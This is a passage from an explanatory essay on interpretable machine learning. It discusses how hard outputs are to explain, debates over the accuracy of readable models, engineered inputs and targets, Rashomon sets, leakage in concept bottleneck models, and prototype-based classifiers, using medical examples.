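Even when people can read a model, explaining its outputs may be hard for a computer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how much computation it takes to explain an output. They compared neural networks with linear models and with a class of diagrams that includes decision trees, and considered only models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

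Their questions are easy to try on the points formula. Suppose the hospital records age only as over 60 or not, gives 4 points to patients over 60, and calls 6 points or more high risk. The patient has 4 points for age and 3 for smoking.

- What is the smallest change that would alter the output? Changing the smoking entry is enough, because it leaves her with 4 points.
- What is the smallest set of entries that guarantees the output? Her age and her smoking guarantee it, because they give 7 points whether or not she has diabetes.
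- If some entries are missing, how many ways of filling them in would give "high risk"? If the record shows only that she smokes, three of the four combinations of age and diabetes would.

Such questions are trivial for three variables. Barceló and colleagues studied how the time needed to answer them grows as models get larger. In the table, "easy" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method is that fast, and most researchers believe none exists.

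| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the output | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of entries that guarantees the output | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Whether a given set of entries guarantees the output | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Number of ways to fill in missing entries that give "yes" | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The results mostly support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) adds the question of how many entries could change without altering the output, which is also easy to answer for trees and linear models and hard for neural networks.

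But some questions about simple models are still hard to answer. The answers along a patient's path through a tree always guarantee her output, yet some of them may be unnecessary, and finding the smallest sufficient set can require an enormous search. For a linear model, a computer can find this set by ranking the entries by how strongly they push towards the output and keeping the top ones until the rest can't reverse it. Counting how many ways of filling in missing entries give a particular output is as hard for linear models as for neural networks, but a computer can quickly get very close to the right number for a linear model, which it can't do for a network. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the points formula, it can quickly find the exact number.

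*Hard to Explain* (2024) describes a case in which the difficulty does move. A doctor may want an explanation to consider only realistic patients, not, say, a 30-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. If a neural network is used to determine which patients are realistic, explaining even a linear model can become as hard as explaining a network. The linear model is as readable as before, but explanations of it now depend on the opaque network.

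These results concern the worst case for a computer, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that the results measure human understanding. A computer can quickly find the smallest change that alters the output of a linear model with 5,000 terms, but the doctor couldn't find it by reading the model. If the model were a tree with eight groups, he could answer all four questions himself.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

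Durán and Jongsma doubted that readable models could do what people want from AI, and many scientists assume that simplicity limits what a model can do. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that simpler models can capture only relatively simple relations. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, such as the hospital's records. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, where the inputs are raw pixels, though she hopes to make some of those models interpretable too.

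Rudin's evidence is now mostly of historical interest. She cites a 2006 paper by the statistician David Hand. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Hand found that simple models often reach more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, but reading the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition for black boxes with explanations added. An additive model that people could read performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

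The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence. Rudin herself says COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model, so its failure to beat three rules is little guide to what a neural network could do.

In newer comparisons, the result depends on which readable model the researchers choose. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with a decision tree and logistic regression, a linear model with a conversion like the hospital's. It uses seven datasets and a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. The better of the two simple models came within about 0.04 of the best black box on five datasets and fell short by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. Logistic regression alone sometimes did badly, scoring 0.22 on one dataset where the best black box scored 0.64.

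GAMs do better when algorithms build their curves from many small trees, each using one variable. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes one such model, the explainable boosting machine, as competitive with random forests and XGBoost, two black boxes that combine many trees. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a suitable formula did best at predicting quantities, while ordinary linear models came near the bottom. Most methods did about equally well at sorting cases into two classes. The study included no black boxes, so its results can't settle the dispute. They do suggest that judging all readable models by a plain linear model overestimates how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one.

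Simple models do sometimes lose accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs are less accurate when the outcome depends on several variables jointly, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, have weak kidneys and take a second drug. A small tree can express this, but a GAM can't, because it fits a separate curve for each variable. Trees can't outperform neural networks on very large datasets whose variables are poorly defined, because each question in a tree concerns only one variable.

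*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents models that aim to match the accuracy of a black box while making only the last step readable. In that step, the model compares a new case with known cases and shows how much weight each known case received. On 55 datasets, the best of these models averaged 82.9 per cent accuracy, against 83.3 per cent for the best related black box. But before the comparison, a neural network turns every case into 512 numbers, which determine which cases count as similar. A doctor could see that the model gave most weight to five former patients, but not why it counted them as similar to the current one.

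Rudin's claim holds up well for tables of meaningful variables if readable models include modern GAMs, but less well if they include only linear models and single trees. A hospital can fit both a readable model and a black box to its own records to find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the readable one. Rudin suggests that the law could require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

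### What the reader comes to know

The points formula makes the function from the given inputs to the output transparent. If the doctor describes any patient by age, smoking and diabetes, he can work out what the formula returns and what it would return if one of the entries were different. For this purpose the formula removes opacity, at least for a doctor who reads it correctly. Whether doctors do so has to be tested by experiment.

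Räz limits his analysis to this function and sets aside how training produced the model and whether the model is right about the world. The function is also only as meaningful as its inputs, and Zachary Lipton warns that developers often have to engineer inputs heavily before a linear model can match a complex one. The hospital could also have used a different function. Rudin expects accurate readable models to be common because many different models fit the same data almost equally well. Some of those models might have put this patient below 10 per cent.

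## Choosing the inputs, the target and one model among many

A formula can be short and still be unreadable, because its inputs may be unreadable. Take the hospital's original neural network, call it g, and define a variable x₁ as whatever g returns for a patient. The hospital can then write:

risk = 0 + 1 × x₁

This is a linear model with one term and a whole-number weight. The doctor can calculate it in his head and say what happens if x₁ rises by 5 percentage points. But it makes the same predictions as the network, and he knows no more about his patient. Anyone can do this with any black box, using either a linear model or a tree ("if x₁ is over 10 per cent, prescribe the drug"). A simple form therefore doesn't guarantee understanding by itself.

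The example is less far-fetched than it looks. The last neuron of a typical network already applies a linear model to variables computed by the earlier layers, then converts the result. Such models fail the decomposability test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* because their inputs have no intuitive explanation. It is harder to say how many real models pass that test.

### Same predictions, different reasons

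Even with plain inputs, there is more than one way to write a formula. Suppose the hospital measures blood pressure in both arms. Let a be the right-arm reading and b the left-arm reading, each in tens of units above 100, so that 140 counts as 4. The score is 3a + b. A statistician would rather work with the sum of the readings and the difference between them, because a large difference can be a sign of narrowed arteries. She rewrites the score:

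3a + b = 2(a + b) + (a − b)

| Patient | a | b | Arm by arm: 3a + b | Sum and difference: 2(a + b) + (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Hill | 4 | 2 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 12 + 2 = 14 |
| Ms Lane | 2 | 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 12 − 2 = 10 |

The two formulas produce the same prediction for every possible patient, but they lead to different explanations. In the arm-by-arm formula, both of Ms Lane's readings raised her score. In the other, her overall pressure raised it and the difference between her arms lowered it. Neither account is wrong, and we can't choose between them by measuring fidelity, because both formulas express the model exactly.

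Both formulas give the same answer for any fully specified change to the record, such as "the left arm goes up by 1 and the right stays the same". They differ only in how they divide the score into contributions, because "change one variable and keep the others fixed" means something different in each. For example, raising a − b by 1 while keeping a + b fixed means raising the right arm by half a unit and lowering the left by half a unit.

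Biologists who model proteins deal with this routinely. A Potts model gives a probability to each possible sequence of amino acids, using one number for each amino acid at each position and another for each pair of amino acids at each pair of positions. The formulas in *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012) give 8 such numbers for a model with two positions and two possible amino acids at each, although 3 would be enough. Many sets of numbers therefore give the same probabilities, and researchers must adopt a convention, called a gauge, before interpreting them. For example, they may measure everything against a reference sequence or make the numbers at each position add up to zero. *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models* (2019) notes that a common measure of how strongly two positions are linked depends on the convention. This dependence does little harm, because researchers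 can state which convention they used and easily translate results between conventions. The hospital could likewise state which variables it used to divide up the score.

A more serious problem arises if a and b are always equal in the data, perhaps because nurses measured one arm and typed the figure into both boxes. Then 3a + b, a + 3b and 4a give every past patient the same score, so they fit equally well. Unlike the statistician's two formulas, these are different functions, and they give Ms Hill 14, 10 and 16. Nothing in the data favours one over the others, so the learning algorithm or the person using it determines the choice. The weights in 3a + b are therefore not evidence that the right arm matters three times as much as the left.

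### Where the function begins

Zachary Lipton's warning about heavily engineered inputs refers to a study of medical data recorded over time, in which linear models came close to neural networks only when their inputs and weights no longer had a plain meaning. An engineered input might be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the last 20 blood-pressure readings, with gaps filled in by the average. Its weight is a single number, but few doctors could explain what that number means for a patient. Neural networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs are easy to understand even though their calculations are not. A developer who switches to a linear model may get simpler calculations but inputs that are harder to understand.

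He adds that weights can depend on which other inputs a model includes. In a model of who catches flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented figures show how:

| Group | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
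| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Everyone | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Vaccinated people caught flu more often overall but less often within each age group, so vaccination has a positive weight in a model without age and a negative weight in a model that includes it.

Räz accepts these points as "valid in substance", but replies that they concern understanding the world with a model, whereas he is analysing people's understanding of the model itself. This is a good answer for the flu example, because someone who reads either model correctly knows exactly what it will return. If they concluded that vaccines cause flu, they would be mistaken about the world.

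The answer works less well for engineered inputs. Räz's account would make the one-term model, risk = x₁, as interpretable as a model can be, unless Räz limits what may count as an input. Yet the doctor doesn't know how the hospital's own program turns a patient's record into a number, which is ignorance about the program rather than about the world.

Räz also has to decide where the function begins. A decision tree becomes a linear model if its inputs are the groups it sorts patients into, with 1 for the patient's own group and 0 for the rest. Räz can treat trees as non-linear only because he takes the inputs from before the sorting, as he explains in a footnote. For the doctor, the function begins with the patient's record, so the doctor also needs to follow any processing of that record.

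### Hand-made and machine-made inputs

Humphreys later wrote about what he called representational opacity, which concerns the representations a model uses. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) describe representations whose features "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts" and ask whether people might never be able to know some of them.

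According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026), Humphreys thought that neural networks have representations of this kind because their representations are implicit and distributed. They are implicit in that people have to infer what they refer to, often without a known method. They are distributed in that many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. In most traditional scientific models, by contrast, a variable stands for one thing.

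Ratti illustrates the difference with brain scans. When developers make features by hand, a psychiatrist helps them choose variables that matter in psychiatry, such as the thickness of the cortex, and the developers calculate the values from the images. Other psychiatrists can ask why they chose a variable and how they measured it. When a machine makes the features, it passes filters over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels in each region, using weights set by training. The resulting numbers, called embeddings, may predict an illness well without representing anything a psychiatrist would recognise. A linear model with 20 of these inputs has a readable form, but a doctor who learns that "component 12 added 0.4" would not know what to examine.

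Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, because this opacity hinders some goals and not others. In cancer genomics, researchers can't turn a large machine-learning model into an account of how genes and proteins interact to cause a tumour. Adding variables tends to improve the model's predictions but makes such an account harder to extract. Researchers who only want to sort tumours into types can soundly test the classification by comparing it with clinical and laboratory measures, although the embeddings remain as opaque as before.

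Hand-made inputs are often hard to understand too, as Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) found in *The Need for Interpretable Features*. They worked with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The social workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a linear model with more than 400 inputs, and a list of how much each input had contributed. People had chosen all the inputs and described them in ordinary language. Even so, most of the users' confusion and distrust came from the inputs rather than the model or the type of explanation. One input was labelled "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another, that two parental dates of birth were missing, lowered the risk score considerably, and a child welfare expert said they couldn't imagine how that would protect a child.

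From this and four other projects, Zytek and colleagues conclude that models are "only as interpretable as their features", and they separate several properties that the word "interpretable" runs together:

| Property of an input | What a user can do | An input that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Tell what the words or codes refer to | "x12" |
| Understandable | Think about it as a real quantity | The logarithm of humidity |
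| Meaningful | See why it might bear on the outcome | Two missing dates of birth |
| Trackable | Find the raw data behind it | An average filled in for a missing value, with no flag |
| Simulatable | Calculate it again from the raw data | "Test grade over time", with no formula |

The hospital's records may lack the fourth property, since a blood test that nobody ordered can look the same as a normal result. Researchers have paid little attention to such distinctions. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 gave even a brief definition and only one measured interpretability by asking users.

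Some of these faults are easy to repair. Developers often rescale inputs to help a model learn, but they can convert them back for the reader and show "age 62" instead of "1.3 standard deviations above average". They can also replace a true-or-false code with "the child has no siblings". Better wording lets a social worker see that the model relies on missing dates of birth and ask the developers why a missing date should lower the risk, but it won't explain the reason.

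### What the model predicts

The same questions apply to the target, the quantity that a model learns to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. Programs of this type cover roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates quoted in the paper. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the program gave the same score. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

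The cause was the target, which was the cost of a patient's care. The program's users treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, report an average gap of $1,800 a year between Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They argue that explaining the model would have drawn attention to costs without revealing the inequality behind them.

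A readable formula would have had the same fault. Suppose the program had been:

predicted cost in dollars = 1,000 × chronic conditions + 500 × visits to a doctor

Two patients each have four chronic conditions. One made six visits last year and the other, who lives far from a clinic, made two. The formula predicts costs of $7,000 for the first and $5,000 for the second. Both predictions may be accurate, and someone who checked the weights against hospital bills would find nothing wrong, but it is a mistake to call the predicted cost "need".

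So this case supports the critics, because reading the formula would not have been enough. It also shows that researchers can sometimes investigate the difficulty that remains. Once they knew that the target was cost, the researchers could compare the scores with signs of illness in patients' records. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they also tried alternative algorithms, judging each by how far it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients over White patients with the same score. This measure may miss undiagnosed conditions in people who rarely see a doctor, but other researchers can recognise that and look for a better one.

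The hospital's heart formula needs a similar check. It is supposed to estimate the chance of a heart attack within ten years. If the statisticians fitted it to heart attacks treated at this hospital, they counted as healthy any patient who moved away and had a heart attack elsewhere. The formula would then give people like them too few points, and reading it would not reveal the error.

### Many models that predict equally well

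Even after the hospital has settled the inputs and the target, many different models may fit its data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss, meaning their error on some chosen measure, is within a relative tolerance ε of the best:

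loss of the model ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest loss found

If the best model has a loss of 0.200 and ε is 5 per cent, every model with a loss of up to 0.210 belongs to the set. The set can be very large. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30, not counting the different weights each variable could have.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that if many models are good, some of them are probably simple, which is good news for supporters of readable models. In the space of all possible models, similar models lie close together. A large region of good models contains complicated curves and everything near them, which often includes a smoother curve. Rudin also explains why the region tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with identical records can turn out differently. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new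 cases, so developers restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.

Heart attacks are noisy in this sense, but the contents of photographs generally aren't, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin uses this difference to explain why complex networks help with images but not with many noisy problems. One of her noisy examples comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO and commented on Breiman's paper. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. A single old dataset proves little about today's networks, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on that dataset. The argument requires noise and simple models that can approximate the complicated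 ones.

In a passage that Rudin quotes, Breiman imagines two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests, yet they "give different pictures of nature's mechanism". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes an arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. It cites work in which models with nearly the same accuracy differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and other work in which advice based on one model failed under another equally good model.

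Suppose the hospital has a second formula, based on age, blood pressure and cholesterol, which predicts past heart attacks as well as the points formula does. It puts the 62-year-old smoker's risk at 8 per cent, below the threshold for the drug, while the points formula puts it at 18. Her doctor can tell her truthfully how much smoking added to her risk under the points formula. But the second formula doesn't include smoking, and he can't justify using one formula over the other by their accuracy, because they have predicted equally well.

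The two conclusions are compatible. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) presents a large Rashomon set both as a chance to choose a model that suits an organisation's priorities and as a reason to question how far the explanations of equally good models can be compared. The problem also affects models that are not readable, such as neural networks. Many other networks would have performed as well as the one chosen, but users are less likely to notice this than they are with a readable model.

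Researchers can reduce the arbitrariness by looking at many good models. One method reports the range of a variable's importance across all of these models. Rudin prefers a method that repeatedly resamples the data, finds the good models for each sample and records how important each variable is in them. For some datasets, researchers can also use a computer to list every good small decision tree. The hospital's choice of tree hardly matters if all the good ones put the patient above 10 per cent, but if half of them put her below, the doctor should know that before he prescribes. These methods still cover only the kinds of model and the variables that the researchers included.

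### Inputs that people can check

Supporters of readable models can accept most of these criticisms and still maintain that opacity has been reduced. The points formula uses age, smoking and diabetes, which people can check without consulting the formula or its makers. The patient's birth certificate gives her age, she can say whether she smokes, and another laboratory can repeat the diabetes test. The credit scores that Zachary Lipton describes are similar. FICO's documentation lists inputs such as the number of late payments and the average age of accounts, which applicants could compare with their own bank records.

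There is no such check on x₁, because the only way to find its value for a patient is to run the network again, which would repeat any mistake. Statisticians can compare x₁ with the heart attacks that patients later have, but they could do that before anyone wrote the one-term formula. That formula therefore leaves the doctor trusting exactly what he trusted before, and the opacity has moved into the input. The points formula reduces the opacity for his purpose. He has to trust three measurements that other people can repeat, together with the statisticians' choice of target and model, and the statisticians can state both choices and show him how the alternatives compare.

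Documentation has limits because an accurate input can stop meaning what it used to. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by getting a higher credit limit while spending as much as before. The ratio on file is still accurate, but it is a weaker indicator of whether they can repay.

Machine-made inputs can sometimes be checked too. Suppose a network uses a tracing of the heart's electrical activity to predict whether the left side of the heart is enlarged. The doctor can't follow how it does this, but he can check the result with an ultrasound scan. If the points formula included this prediction, he would have to take one more input on trust, but he could order a scan for any patient he was unsure about.

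## Models built from human concepts and prototypes

Some developers build the whole model around intermediate results that people can check, such as the predicted enlargement of the heart. A neural network processes the raw image, but the model has to base its decision on features people can name, such as a bone spur, or examples they can look at, such as a stored picture of a tumour.

### Predicting concepts before the label

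A concept bottleneck model works in two steps, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write as a function inside another function:

concepts: c = g(x)

label: y = f(c) = f(g(x))

Here x is an image, g is a deep network that gives each concept a score, and f is a simpler model that predicts the label y from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues built one model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another of their models sorted photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. f was a linear model for the birds but a small neural network for the knees, so people could read the knee model's concept scores but not how f combined them.

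Developers need training images that people have labelled with concepts as well as answers. They can then train the two parts in three ways:

| Training | How f learns | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the concepts that people recorded | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | From the scores of a finished g | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | At the same time as g | 0.418 | 19.9% |
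| Ordinary network | Without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises a combined error:

error in the label + λ × error in the concepts

A large λ keeps the scores close to the concepts people recorded, and a small one gives priority to predicting the label. On the X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, the joint model came closest to the ordinary network's accuracy, but its λ was only 0.01.

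A user can also correct a concept's score. Suppose a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur. She sets the bone spur score to zero, and f calculates a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. The same procedure shows her what the model would have predicted without the bone spur. It doesn't show her what causes arthritis, since a concept such as swelling could help to predict the disease without causing it.

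This seems to clearly reduce opacity. An ordinary network gives the radiologist only a grade, whereas here she can compare ten statements with the X-ray. She still has to trust that the score for "bone spur" gives f information only about bone spurs.

### What a score carries besides its name

Suppose a network scores photographs of bats and birds for the concept "has wings", and gives every bat 0.81 and every bird 0.84. Both scores correctly indicate wings, but f can learn to answer "bird" whenever the score is above 0.825 and so classify every photograph correctly. A user who reads that the animal is a bird because it has wings has not learned why it isn't a bat, since bats have wings too. If she raises a bat's score from 0.81 to 1 because she is certain it has wings, f changes its answer to "bird".

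Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the score carries information that the concept's name does not convey. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it happens even when g is trained without the labels. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to score the remaining digits for "is a four" and "is a five". The right answer was always no, so the concepts couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the two scores, distinguished them with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, so it also carries information about the image's general appearance.

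Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues created artificial cases with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the label was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the facts as concepts. Those two facts settle the label when they agree, but the label depends on the third when they disagree, so accuracy from two facts alone cannot exceed 75 per cent. The model exceeded 90 per cent because its two concept scores also carried information about the missing fact. Adding a spare, unnamed score did not reliably keep that information out of the named ones.

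The same researchers also replaced meaningful concepts with random ones. Each random concept divided the images by an arbitrary boundary in the space of pixel values, so it had no meaning that anyone could name. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no concepts | Accuracy with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
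| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw all the pixels reached 99 per cent accuracy. So a model with a hundred meaningless concepts can achieve most of a black box's accuracy. If a developer reports 92 per cent accuracy for a model with a hundred named concepts, that figure alone doesn't show that the names are related to the labels.

A network may also score a concept correctly without looking at the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post hoc explanations and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, though this finding is only as reliable as those explanations. The way Koh and colleagues prepared the bird data suggests how a network could score concepts without looking for them. Their concept labels were noisy, so they assigned attributes by majority vote and labelled every crow as black-winged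 if most crows in the data had black wings. A network can score well on such labels by recognising crows, even in a photograph that hides the wings.

### Measuring leakage, and whether to remove it

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a score with the concept it is named after:

leakage = (information the score gives about the label − information the concept gives about the label) ÷ uncertainty about the label

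A negative result counts as zero. With equal numbers of bats and birds, knowing that an animal has wings gives no information about which it is, while the score fully determines which it is, so leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure applies the same idea to pairs of concepts, to check whether the score for one gives too much information about the other.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with almost the same accuracy on concepts (99.3 and 99.5 per cent) and on labels (99.0 and 99.1 per cent). When they corrected every concept in both, the first model predicted labels as accurately as a label predictor trained on the true concepts, but the second fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight test settings, models with more leakage into the label tended to fall further short, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

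The usual remedies are to train the two parts separately and to round each score to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that did both. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that leakage persists in a weaker form with yes-or-no concepts. Both findings can hold because rounded scores can still leak information through their errors. If g misses wings mainly on bats, f can exploit those errors, but only if it learns from g's scores, and under independent training it learns from the concepts people recorded instead. Increasing λ in joint training also reduces leakage, though Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never reached zero and that a very large λ could prevent the model from learning the label.

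Concept embedding models instead replace each score with a list of numbers, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for hidden information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models may be even less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage may be worth keeping. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that can't use anything outside the list will be inaccurate. If the list for classifying animals leaves out scales, for example, the model will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and responds properly to corrections, and he proposes training models to predict the right label after someone has corrected all the concepts.

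This would protect the user who raises the bat's score, but she still wouldn't know what the model relied on. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may store signs of spread in the score for aggressiveness. Even if the model handles corrections well, a doctor who reads that score doesn't know that it also reflects spread. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either. That seems wrong, because if a model used only yes-or-no answers about the biopsy, the doctor could see which answers led to the recommendation and what they left out, even though the model would often recommend the wrong treatment.

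Developers can also do without concept labels from people. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a design in which a language model proposes the concepts and a second model, CLIP, rates how well each image matches each concept's name. The meaning of the scores therefore depends on how CLIP rates a match. People can still compare a score with the picture, but nobody has done so for the training images, and Espinosa Zarlenga points out that specialised fields may lack a model able to judge their concepts.

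### Deciding by likeness to examples

A prototype model explains its decisions with examples. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes two such models for identifying birds. ProtoPNet stores ten small image patches for each of 200 species. It searches a new photograph for the region most similar to each patch, multiplies the similarity scores by weights, adds them up for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the patch is present in the photograph.

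The explanation reads "this part of the bird looks like that part of an earlier bird". Any two pictures are alike in some respects and different in others, so a reader also needs to know which respect counted. The two patches might share a colour, a pattern of feathers or merely the same lighting. In ProtoPNet and its successors, a formula decides:

similarity = log((d + 1) ÷ (d + ε))

Here ε is a very small number and d is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, one for the stored patch and one for the region of the new photograph. If ε is 0.0001, similarity is about 9.2 when d is 0, and 0.7 when d is 1. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but a deep network produces the lists, and its training determines which differences between pictures make d large. What makes two patches count as similar is therefore as opaque as the network.

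Kim and colleagues compared the models' similarity scores with people's ratings. They found almost no correlation for ProtoTree (0.06) and no significant correlation for ProtoPNet.

They also tested whether explanations help people to spot mistakes. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited online, and included two methods that produce heatmaps. GradCAM adds its heatmap to a black box afterwards. BagNet is interpretable by design, because it adds up evidence from small patches and its heatmap shows exactly the values it adds. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In another, they saw four predictions with explanations and had to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The bird results were:

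| Method | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Picked the right one of four, when the model had done so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The models designed to be interpretable did no better than GradCAM at helping people choose among four predictions, but when the model was wrong, GradCAM users did little better than chance. ProtoTree users had trouble judging whether a patch was present. Confusion about decision trees does not explain ProtoTree's poor result, since participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple tree.

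*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity scores and divided the prototypes by species, which is not how many of these models reach a decision. It also says people are unreliable at rating vague qualities on a fine scale. The objection has some merit, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full version overwhelming. A stronger reason for caution is that the participants were not bird experts and did not see the species names. An expert might know which markings matter and could reject a match based on the wrong ones.

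### Using radiologists' knowledge to choose the prototypes

Radiologists describe a mass on a breast X-ray partly by its edge. A clearly defined edge suggests that the mass is harmless, and spikes suggest cancer. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) tried to make a prototype model follow this practice. Their first attempt, an ordinary ProtoPNet, had high accuracy on validation data but used medically irrelevant parts of the image.

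They therefore built more of the radiologists' knowledge into training. Their data consisted of 1,136 images from 484 patients. Radiologists drew a box around each mass, and one of them labelled the type of edge. On 30 images, a radiologist also marked the exact parts of the edge that identified its type. Training then penalised any prototype that responded outside the marked area. The finished system had 11 prototypes for three types of edge, and it turned its scores for these types into a score for cancer with a linear formula:

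cancer score = −16 × clearly defined − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiked

A second formula converts this score into a probability. A radiologist can see that only spikes raise the score and can compare the reported edge type with the image.

Barnett and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability of ranking a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless mass, so guessing would score 0.5. Their system scored 0.84, an ordinary network 0.87 and radiologists 0.91. The test included only 75 masses, so the plausible ranges overlap, at 0.74 to 0.94 for the system and 0.85 to 0.97 for the radiologists. The radiologists had more information than the system, but they used ordinary monitors and had to estimate probabilities, which they don't do in their normal work. The cases were also easier than those in a clinic, because Barnett and colleagues left out masses with obscured edges, about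 half of the collection.

The system agreed with the radiologist on the type of edge more closely than radiologists had agreed with one another in earlier studies. But it had learned from that same radiologist's labels, so part of this agreement may reflect one person's habits. Human judgment partly determined in what respect two images counted as alike. The radiologist decided which masses belonged together, and marks on 30 images indicated which areas were relevant. The network still learned how to compare those areas through training.

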